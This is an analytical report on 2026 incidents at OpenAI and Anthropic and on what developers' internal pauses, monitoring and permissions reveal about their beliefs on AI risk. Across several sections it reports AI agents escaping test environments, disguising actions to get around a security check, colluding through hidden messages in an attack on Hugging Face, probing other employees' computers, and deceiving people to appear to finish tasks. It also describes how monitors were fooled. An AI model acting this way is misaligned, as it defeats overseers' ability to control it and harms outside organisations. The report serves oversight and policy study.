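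The trigger was a series of unwanted actions, including the unauthorised post on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they reached the limits of their test environment, but this one kept trying for an hour until it found a way out. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private answers to a problem. When a security check stopped it, the model disguised what it was doing and tried again, while telling the user that it was getting around the check. OpenAI concluded that its controls had a general weakness because they checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even if the whole sequence was not.

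OpenAI withdrew the model from the staff who had been using it. It does not say in its account how many there were or how long the pause lasted, but they seem to have had the model back by about the end of June. Before restoring access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

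OpenAI tested these safeguards by rerunning a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, but not all. In one case they missed, the model tried to get into other employees' computers without good reason. OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity and restored limited access.

During the pause, those staff could not use a model capable of original mathematics. Some disruption continued after the pause, because OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and then had to adjust it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

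### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since the model's return. The same day, its investigators connected OpenAI agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents behind most of the attack ran on an experimental model that the company had never meant to release. They were taking a cybersecurity test that included many tasks no OpenAI model had solved. Agents that got stuck found ways to reach the internet and searched for the answers. METR's independent investigation (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

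OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service they had been using to communicate. The security team rebuilt the service, but the leaders handling the problem didn't know about the messages. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were in contact again.

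Restrictions on staff use could not have prevented the attack, because no employee was using these agents for ordinary work. OpenAI's monitors covered most internal use of coding agents and many training runs, but not the evaluations in which the attack began. Those evaluations also lacked some of the protections OpenAI gave its customers. The company estimates its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. A developer can evidently be careful about how its engineers use a model but much less careful about what the model does during a test.

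OpenAI's response went much further than the spring pause. It quarantined the experimental model's weights and stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any job that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it restored a more limited and secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

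OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, although smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing. These measures mainly affected researchers whose experiments needed the suspended tools, rather than staff who used AI for everyday work.

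### Astra and the August pause

Test results led to the next pause. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

The day after OpenAI reached that conclusion, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in internal activities involving Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, and better protection for the model's weights. Work that already met them could continue. Eleven days later, a significant number of activities were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety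 and alignment research into the new environments first. This order suggests that the company was worried about misalignment, and not only about getting its product back on schedule.

OpenAI had largely committed itself to this response in advance, since its *Preparedness Framework* required extra safeguards during the development of a Critical model. OpenAI adopted this version of the framework in 2025, so the requirement is evidence of what its leaders believed then. The new evidence from August 2026 is their decision that the requirement might now apply.

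OpenAI's leaders had some discretion in that decision. They can reject recommendations from the internal group that advises on safeguards, and they could have waited for firmer results before acting. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

OpenAI said its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That is a considerable amount for a company that also needs computing power for customers and research. OpenAI said the wider security work had caused great cost and delay, but gave no figure for either.

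### The September halt

On 20 September, another experimental model escaped a training environment that should have kept it offline and asked an outside chatbot for help with a research question. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, so the model kept running for two and a half more hours until someone shut it down by hand.

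Five days after the escape, OpenAI announced that it was suspending training and evaluations of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. The suspension of tool use restricted staff as well as research. Without tools, a model can answer an engineer's questions but can't run programs or change files, so engineers lost much of what makes a coding agent useful.

OpenAI told Condon that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to have to pause again. It required itself to confirm that its fixes worked and to carry out further simulated attacks before restarting work. It decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new run with improvements to alignment instead.

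The suspension ended within about four weeks of the announcement. On 23 October, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. According to the headline, frontier training resumed without internet access.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company tested the new arrangements by having its strongest models attack them. The models found weaknesses in the isolated machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between separate tasks. OpenAI had already spent much of the summer strengthening these defences, so its earlier repairs had left serious gaps.

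During the suspension, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those that aviation and nuclear companies use. OpenAI called this a long-term aim and admitted that the same rigour would be hard to reach with AI models.

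### The rules of 18 November

In November, OpenAI combined its precautions into one set of rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

During research, OpenAI trains models offline and automatically stops the work if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. It also has a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That would be much faster than the two and a half hours in September. But the 35 seconds start from the instruction, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act.

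The rules for internal deployment call for alignment tests and close monitoring of the model's behaviour. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) had described OpenAI's monitoring three weeks earlier. Detectors read a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to AI reviewers and investigators, and people respond at the end. On 9 November the company had also introduced Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads, which is listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page.

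OpenAI's headings mention misuse only in connection with external deployment, which fits the earlier point that a developer's limits on its own staff suggest that it fears misalignment more than misuse. OpenAI may well have other controls against a rogue employee, but its published rules for internal deployment are mainly about the model.

The rules also have no end date, unlike the pauses. A company that pauses use of a model may think that model has a fault engineers can repair. Permanent monitoring makes more sense if the company expects later models to misbehave too.

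### How the rules changed after the incidents

Comparing OpenAI before and after its incidents avoids some of the problems of comparing it with other companies. The company's business, managers and need to keep engineers productive changed little between June and August 2026, while its rules changed a great deal.

| Practice | Before the July attack | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of tests in which models use tools | Absent from the evaluations that led to the attack | Required for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
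| Response to the most severe alerts | Less clear rules on who must respond | Staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| Internet access during frontier training | Disabled in many environments, though agents found indirect routes | Barred, with an automatic stop if a model gets through |
| Stopping and restarting a run | Less clear rules on who could decide | Clearer authority, and a halt within 35 seconds of an instruction |

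The natural explanation is that OpenAI had underestimated the risk. By its own account, before July the company concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs because it considered them the most dangerous kinds of work. It must therefore have considered the unmonitored evaluations less dangerous, and it changed its view after the attack.

An incident can change a company's rules without changing its estimate of the probability of harm. In a hypothetical case, monitoring a set of evaluations costs $20 million and halves the chance of a serious escape. If an escape would cost the company $500 million, monitoring is worthwhile when the chance of one is above 8%. After a first escape, the company might expect a second to cost $1 billion, because customers and courts would be less forgiving, and monitoring would then be worthwhile above 4%. A company that put the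 chance at 5% all along would start monitoring only after the first escape.

OpenAI's statements help to distinguish these possibilities. It called the attack a "warning shot" and said that agents could now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. These claims concern what the models can do rather than the damage another scandal would cause. Its leaders probably revised both figures upwards.

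A second complication is that the models changed. OpenAI had good reason to be stricter with Astra than with any earlier model, even if its opinion of the older models stayed the same. But that can't explain the new monitoring rule for tests, which also applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI already had when the attack happened.

OpenAI told Fortune that the August safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack and pointed to its existing commitment to pause. This is only partly convincing, because in its own post of 18 August OpenAI said it introduced the first restrictions immediately after the attack and cited both the attack and the Astra results as reasons for urgency. The framework explains the restrictions on Astra much better than those imposed before 7 August.

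The missed warnings also limit what the old rules reveal, because the rules reflected the beliefs of whoever set them, and some of their colleagues had reason to be more worried. The team that saw agents exchanging messages in May had evidence of danger that the people in charge of the July response didn't have.

### Lawsuits, publicity and government pressure

Fear of legal trouble would also lead a company to tighten its rules after an attack. The law on hacking by AI agents is unsettled. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence depends on knowingly breaking into a system, which OpenAI may not have done. But after July, the company could no longer plausibly claim not to know what its agents might do. It also faced a Senate investigation, and in November California sued it over the attack, two days before OpenAI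 published the staged rules.

OpenAI announced most of the safeguards between August and October, before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit can't explain them. A general fear of liability could, but that fear would itself involve some belief in the danger, because a company's lawyers worry about a second attack only if they think one could happen.

Publicity is another possible motive. Hutchins called OpenAI's disclosure of the July attack "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Alarm can also impress investors, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at the time. Investors might have welcomed signs of responsibility, but probably not a delayed product.

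OpenAI is also the only source for most of the claims about its sacrifices, so they need the same caution. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a company post in which OpenAI said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued for rules that would apply to every developer. Such claims support a policy OpenAI favours, because the case for making rivals pause too is stronger if the disadvantage seems large.

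Government pressure to slow down came mostly from Congress. According to Condon, lawmakers and technical experts were urging AI companies to slow down by the time of the September halt, but President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. None of this suggests that a federal order caused the pauses, though a company might well pause to try to avoid stricter laws.

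These explanations fit the spring pause least well. The public didn't know about the model's behaviour, no outside company had suffered a break-in, and staff had regained access weeks before OpenAI wrote about it. A wish for good publicity could explain why OpenAI published the blog post, but it could hardly explain why it paused access.

The September halt is more ambiguous. OpenAI announced it five days after the escape it gave as the reason, but only hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on government websites. It may have needed those days to investigate, but bad publicity probably influenced at least the timing. The spring pause resembles the private pause in the earlier worked example, which raised an observer's confidence to 71%. The September halt is closer to the publicised one, which raised it only to 33%.

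### Mowshowitz's objection

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the spring pause and OpenAI's detailed account of it, but he wasn't satisfied with how the pause ended. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, he argued that the company had mostly built better defences around a model that was still willing to get around its instructions to finish a task. He considers such defences, known as AI control, a useful extra layer of protection, but he complains that developers have come to expect misaligned models and respond only when the misalignment interferes with a planned use.

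OpenAI did change the model itself. It found that its models tended to forget instructions during long sessions, and it said that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. If forgetting was the main cause of the trouble, that training was a real fix. But forgetting can't explain why the model disguised its actions after a security check had stopped it, because the model said openly that it was getting around the check.

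Later events mostly support Mowshowitz. In early July, OpenAI repaired the service that its agents had been misusing and restarted the tests, but the agents soon got around the repair. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that Astra and the other unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". In September, a model escaped from an environment that the company had spent weeks strengthening.

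OpenAI seems to have moved some way towards his position since then. After the July attack, it expanded its training on when to stop, so that agents would ask for help or give up safely when a task was broken or impossible. It also began to train agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It went further when it abandoned the model that escaped in September, because it gave up work already done on the model instead of putting it behind stronger barriers.

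The objection affects how observers should interpret a return to normal use. OpenAI restored access to the long-running model after deciding that the benefits outweighed the remaining risk under the new monitoring, even though its own tests had shown that the model wasn't fully aligned. OpenAI didn't say that the danger had passed and probably didn't believe it, so observers shouldn't infer that belief from the end of the pause.

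### Similar incidents at other developers

Agents at other developers have also escaped from test environments, as OpenAI's did. Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped from one and hacked three organisations. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that a Meta model had also escaped during internal testing. The article described OpenAI's slowdown as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer delaying a model specifically because of its cyber capabilities.

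Anthropic responded differently from OpenAI. In August it published a 186-page risk report and said it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as the safeguards described in the report were in place. Axios called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more openly cautious company. Anthropic may have thought its models were less dangerous than OpenAI's or that its safeguards were better. Or it may have judged the risk to be the same but been less willing to pause. The companies' conduct doesn't show which explanation is right.

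Outsiders would find it hard to detect a pause at Google DeepMind, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI. The public learned of OpenAI's spring pause only because the company chose to describe it after restoring access. A developer that has never announced a pause may not have needed one, may have ignored a reason for one, or may have paused without announcing it.

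## How widely developers use the models they warn about

OpenAI's pauses interrupted what had become normal practice. For most of 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI relied heavily on AI agents, including to build the next generation of models. These permissions are as much evidence of a company's beliefs as its restrictions are, because allowing a use implies that the company considers the risk acceptable.

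### What Anthropic lets Claude do

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after Claude Mythos Preview's 24-hour review, Anthropic described how its staff were using the model. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that they used it heavily for coding, generating data and other autonomous work. They used it in research, model training, security and the safeguards on Anthropic's products, not always with frequent human involvement.

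The model did not have permission to manage access controls, the settings that determine who can reach which systems. A model that could change these settings might grant itself almost any other permission, and engineers probably lose little time by making the changes themselves.

Anthropic didn't claim such limits were enough. It said Mythos Preview had the opportunity to do most of the harmful things the company worried about, such as undermining safety research, planting back doors in code and corrupting later models' training data. Its "very low" overall risk rating therefore depended on its belief that the model was unlikely to try any of them, and that monitoring would probably reveal repeated attempts.

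The model had already caused two incidents by accidentally deleting large numbers of jobs running on Anthropic's computers. Automated monitors flagged both, but the next stage of the system didn't pass them on to a person, probably because it was meant to catch more sinister behaviour. Anthropic kept using the model, so the company evidently considered the risk of such mistakes acceptable.

Six months later, Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) covered the original October filing. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) covered the amended version of 2 November, which added that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

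In June, Anthropic had put the increase at eight times, according to The Decoder. Tom's Hardware reported that the company called lines of code a poor measure of output and thought even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the real gain. The same caution applies to the later figure.

One reason is that human review of the code had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which holds that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If an engineer spends 40% of her week writing code and Claude cuts that time to zero, the other 60% of her work still takes as long as before, so she finishes her work about 1.7 times as fast.

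Anthropic's estimate of who leads the work is more informative about how much it trusts its models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. The scale runs from no use of AI to full automation. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

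To place its own work on this scale, Anthropic gathered about 15,000 research and development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on more than 90% and did none of it fully autonomously.

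The 90% and 26% figures are compatible because a model can write nearly all the code while people decide what to build and whether to accept the result. Anyone who used the 90% figure to measure delegation would greatly overestimate how much of its research Anthropic has handed over.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI says 98% of its employees use its coding agent, Codex (Constantin, *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, June 2026). Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for work inside the company. They measured use by the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that models generated for each employee. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the monthly total grew more than 50-fold for the median researcher and 13-fold for the median legal employee.

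These figures are evidence of how useful OpenAI's staff find Codex, but weak evidence of whether the company fears misalignment. A lawyer who drafts contracts with Codex presumably thinks it drafts well, but she can use it without having an opinion on whether it might sabotage a training run. Her work also gives it little opportunity to sabotage one.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported that by mid-August, OpenAI's research teams were getting 3.1 workdays from agents for every human workday. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judged results and decided whether to expand, pause or deploy a system.

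OpenAI published more detailed measurements on 18 November in a second *Research acceleration* post. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models. Some researchers' agents were using up to $23,000 worth of computing a day. A company that spends this much must expect a large benefit, so it could allow this use and still be considerably worried about the risk.

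OpenAI's 3.1 workdays and Anthropic's 26% aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counted time and Anthropic classified tasks. OpenAI's figure may also include time agents spent on work that people later discarded.

Equivalent figures for Google and Meta are harder to find. Google said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, but that figure dates from October 2024, before the current generation of coding agents. Meta's heavy spending on internal AI use isn't a good measure of how much it trusts its own models, because its engineers relied on Claude Code and Codex.

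### What METR found inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers all four companies, but for an earlier period, 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR used its inside access, which included the models' written reasoning, to assess what agents could do across each company, rather than testing one model shortly before its release.

METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that they couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or protected one from a determined attempt to shut it down.

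METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions. They did so to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it, and not as part of a plan to seize power. An agent that runs short of computing power might therefore take more without permission. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

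The opportunity came largely from the permissions that staff gave their agents. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Rob Wiblin says an agent can usually use the same tools as the employee who runs it, including tools for starting jobs on cloud computers. The systems that monitor agents did not cover some of those jobs. He adds that most people who use agents at technology companies turn off approval requests because frequent requests make the agent slower and more annoying to use.

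Wiblin was describing the technology industry in general, and he allows that AI developers may be more careful. But his description fits what Anthropic had said about its own staff. They often gave Mythos Preview tasks lasting hours or days and usually reviewed its work, because they knew it made mistakes such as writing insecure code or overstating research results. Much of the human approval therefore came after the agent had acted.

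Companies were stricter about model weights. Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights, according to Wiblin. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and he knew of none at Meta. The rule also protects weights from thieves and disloyal employees, so it is only weak evidence that a company fears its own model.

METR's David Rein also spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model. He was able to disable or fool the company's monitors with modest effort. But he could plan in private, while a current model has to do its hardest thinking in writing that monitors can read. METR thought the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes.

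The models were also poor at strategy. Rein compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective ways to get around the monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models were hardly better than chance at telling them apart. He estimated that the company would catch a misaligned Claude within days or at most weeks. Much of the safety of heavy internal use in early 2026 therefore came from the models' limitations, which METR expected to shrink within months.

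METR's dependence on the companies' cooperation limits what its report can show. Because any company could withdraw silently, readers can't tell whether a fifth company started the exercise and left after seeing unwelcome results. METR also would contest redactions only for strong reasons and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report does little to show whether Google, say, required more human approval than Meta.

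These arrangements would tend to bias the report in the companies' favor. They give readers little reason to doubt METR's finding that small rogue deployments were plausible, since no participant would have been eager to publish it. The reassuring half of the conclusion calls for more caution, although it rests partly on METR's own tests of the models.

### Oversight as use grew

A company that sees heavy use as dangerous but worthwhile should invest more in oversight as use increases. Anthropic has done this with automated oversight. In April, the company said that its measures for blocking an agent's actions were not specifically designed to prevent the kinds of sabotage covered in its risk report. By August, it was screening every action before an agent carried it out. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that about 30,000 agents were working on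 Anthropic's main internal platform at a time, and that the screening blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, which works out to over 21,000 blocked actions.

The rate could be low because the agents rarely attempted dangerous actions or because the screening often missed them. Many of the blocked actions were presumably mistakes like deleting the jobs.

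Human oversight of finished work doesn't seem to have grown at the same pace. In April, Anthropic's researchers read about 50 of the most worrying records of agents' work each week. In August, automated monitors flagged about 100,000 records a week for a closer look, and people still read about 50. Anthropic either had come to trust its monitors to choose the right 50 or didn't have enough people to read more.

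The April system also didn't cover most evaluations, which is the kind of work OpenAI's agents were doing when they began their attack on Hugging Face three months later. Anthropic kept records of most evaluations, so it could investigate afterwards. Like OpenAI, Anthropic seems to have regarded testing as less dangerous than everyday use by staff.

### Three explanations for heavy use

A company may use its models heavily because it thinks the risk is low, because it thinks the benefit is worth a high risk, or because it feels its competitors leave it no choice. The amount of use doesn't show which explanation is right.

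Suppose a developer values having AI do much of its research at $2 billion, whatever its rivals do. While rivals are doing the same, this is worth another $3 billion to the developer, because it would otherwise fall behind. A serious accident would cost the developer $50 billion.

| Company's estimate of the chance of an accident | Expected loss | Decision while rivals use AI heavily | Decision if rivals verifiably stopped |
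|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $250 million | Allow | Allow |
| 3% | $1.5 billion | Allow | Allow |
| 7% | $3.5 billion | Allow | Restrict |

While the race continues, an outsider sees the same conduct from all three companies. The example also leaves out losses to everyone else, so even the company with the lowest estimate might be taking a risk that society would reject.

As models become more useful, a developer's decision to use them is weaker evidence that it considers them safe, because a larger benefit justifies a larger risk. The benefit now seems very large. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. A company that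 let engineers use a mediocre coding assistant in 2023 must have thought it fairly safe, but allowing Claude to speed up research in 2026 doesn't imply the same confidence.

Anthropic's low risk rating supports the first explanation, but only for how it was using Mythos Preview in April. In its share filing, the company warned that using AI to build more capable AI could pose a considerable safety risk, especially if it sharply accelerated progress. It also said it didn't expect that Claude could safely build successive generations of frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Anthropic can consistently believe that its current use is safe enough and that full automation would not be.

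OpenAI has come closest to saying that the risk is high but worth taking. Fortune (2026) quoted the company admitting that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. OpenAI is still working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly because it hopes such a system could help solve alignment.

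If better safety research is a large part of the benefit of using agents, companies should be using them for a lot of safety research. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its research computing power to safety, and 12% of the computing power for research that AI carried out itself. These figures may understate its safety work, because safety research often needs less computing power than training a frontier model, and Anthropic classified work as capabilities research if it advanced safety and capabilities equally. Even so, they suggest that most of the benefit Anthropic gets from its agents is faster progress on capabilities.

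Anthropic has also blamed competition. In June, its *When AI builds itself* called for a way, verifiable by developers, to slow or pause frontier development, on the grounds that a pause by one company would merely change who was in the lead. Anthropic expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September, it said it would expect its internal-use figures to shift if companies coordinated on pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

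A company that promises to slow down if everyone else does gives up nothing until the others agree, and competition is a convenient excuse for something it wants to do anyway. Still, people at rival companies describe the problem in similar terms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Signing a statement also takes little effort, but the employees were asking for something that might slow their own employers.

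OpenAI's September halt, which its rivals had not agreed to match, shows that competition doesn't always prevent a developer from stopping. Competition had increased the disadvantages of stopping, but OpenAI evidently decided that continuing would be worse.

### What would separate the explanations

The best test of why a company uses its models heavily would be a verified slowdown by several developers at once. A company that had done so only because of competition, such as the one with the 7% estimate in the table, should then cut back willingly, while one that considered the risk low would cut back only if forced.

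Limits that developers set for themselves would provide a weaker test, but sooner. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers commit not to train models beyond certain levels of capability until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One of his measures was pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before its later training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's loss figures but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. If a developer kept to such a limit while rivals went past it, competition would be a poor explanation for its conduct. Relaxing the limit soon after a rival's launch would suggest that competition had influenced the decision.

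The timing of changes in permissions could also help show why a company uses models it warns about. A company that is worried but sees a large benefit should give its agents new powers only once its monitoring has improved. One that feels forced by competition would be more likely to grant them when a rival pulls ahead, whether or not its monitoring is ready. A dated list of what agents may do, published with safety test results, would help outsiders check which pattern a company follows.

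Internal risk estimates would be more direct evidence of what developers believe, particularly if staff wrote them down before managers decided what to allow. Amodei and Altman have both said they support giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so some outsiders may eventually see such estimates. The public might still see little of this evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data and interviewed employees. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster.

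## Public safety claims compared with internal conduct

A developer can consistently warn the public about a model while its staff use it all day, if the benefit is large enough to justify the risk. Although the contrast may look hypocritical, it does not by itself show that the developer's public claims misrepresent what it believes.

### What would count as a contradiction

A company's public claim contradicts its internal rule only if both concern the same model, kind of use and danger at the same time, and the company couldn't sensibly hold to both. In the earlier example of a coding agent, a ban made sense only if the company put the chance of an accident above 2%. If its leaders had imposed that ban while telling the public that the chance was below 0.1%, they couldn't have believed the public figure.

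Developers describe risk in words such as "low" instead of figures, and these words are vague enough to be consistent with almost any internal rule. A company may also make a false claim sincerely, by describing safeguards it believes are working and later discovering that they weren't.

A comparison can have one of four results:

- **Consistent:** someone who knew only the public claim would have expected the conduct.
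- **Stricter inside:** the company took more care with its own staff and systems than the claim would lead the public to expect.
- **Looser inside:** the company took less care than the claim implies.
- **No bearing on safety:** the rule would make just as much sense if the AI were harmless.

### Google and Amazon

For a few months in 2023, Google's rule for staff testing Bard was stricter than its notice to the public, because only the staff rule covered internal information. From June, Google gave both groups much the same advice. Neither set of instructions implied that Bard posed any danger beyond the risk to confidential information.

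Google's current claims are harder to test. Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) describes a "multi-layered approach" to governing AI, from model development to monitoring after launch. That description is so general that almost any staff rule would be consistent with it, and critics could show a contradiction only if Google also named something it would not do.

By selling Claude Code to its cloud customers, Amazon implies that the tool is fit for serious work. In early 2026, its own engineers needed approval to use it on production code. They could still use Claude models through Kiro, so the rule doesn't show that Amazon thought the models were unsafe, a belief that would have contradicted its implied claim. The rule might still reflect a worry about the software around the models, which Amazon's customers would have wanted to know about.

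### Anthropic's risk ratings

In April 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating covered only the risk that the model, acting on its own inside a powerful organisation, might do something that made a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic's example of "much more likely" was an increase of at least half in the chance of a global catastrophe. The rating excluded honest mistakes by the model and deliberate misuse by people, so the jobs that Mythos Preview accidentally deleted don't contradict it.

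Anthropic's conduct in the spring was consistent with the rating. A company that thought the risk was very low but higher than before would let staff use the model heavily, though it might well spend an extra day testing it first.

Another passage in the same document is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's later conduct. In it, the company admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It thought these errors posed no significant risk with Mythos Preview, but said they reflected a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models. By August, staff were heavily using a more capable model, which Anthropic called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

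Anthropic had made some improvements by then, such as screening its agents' actions before they happened. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the company's August report, Mowshowitz points to a serious failure of monitoring. During one evaluation, agents had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and they hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic found out only when it searched its old records after OpenAI's troubles. Mowshowitz asks how the company can be sure it would notice a model misbehaving in its everyday work. Anthropic's internal practices were probably looser than its April statement implied, although it's unclear how many of the failures came after that statement.

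In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models' abilities. According to Mowshowitz, the detailed argument in the report still supported a rating of "very low", and Anthropic chose "low" to allow for its uncertainty.

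In February, Anthropic described the risk from its models as "very low". Long after publishing that rating, it changed it to "low" because it had overlooked the platforms on which contractors chat with its models to provide feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's internal practice in February was therefore looser than it told the public, apparently without its knowledge. The change of label itself shouldn't be given too much weight, since Anthropic has also mixed up the two labels within one document. In June, it had to correct the system card for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which gave the alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body.

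Nobody outside Anthropic had to approve the August rating. In April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, gained the power to request an outside review of risk reports. Mowshowitz notes that the trust didn't request one in August and thinks it should next time.

The higher rating also didn't commit Anthropic to using its models less. Earlier versions of its safety framework required expensive safeguards, or even a pause, when a model reached certain levels of capability. Anthropic removed many of these requirements in February. One of its reasons, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a higher level. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the levels were meant to bind Anthropic to its commitments even when keeping them became a burden.

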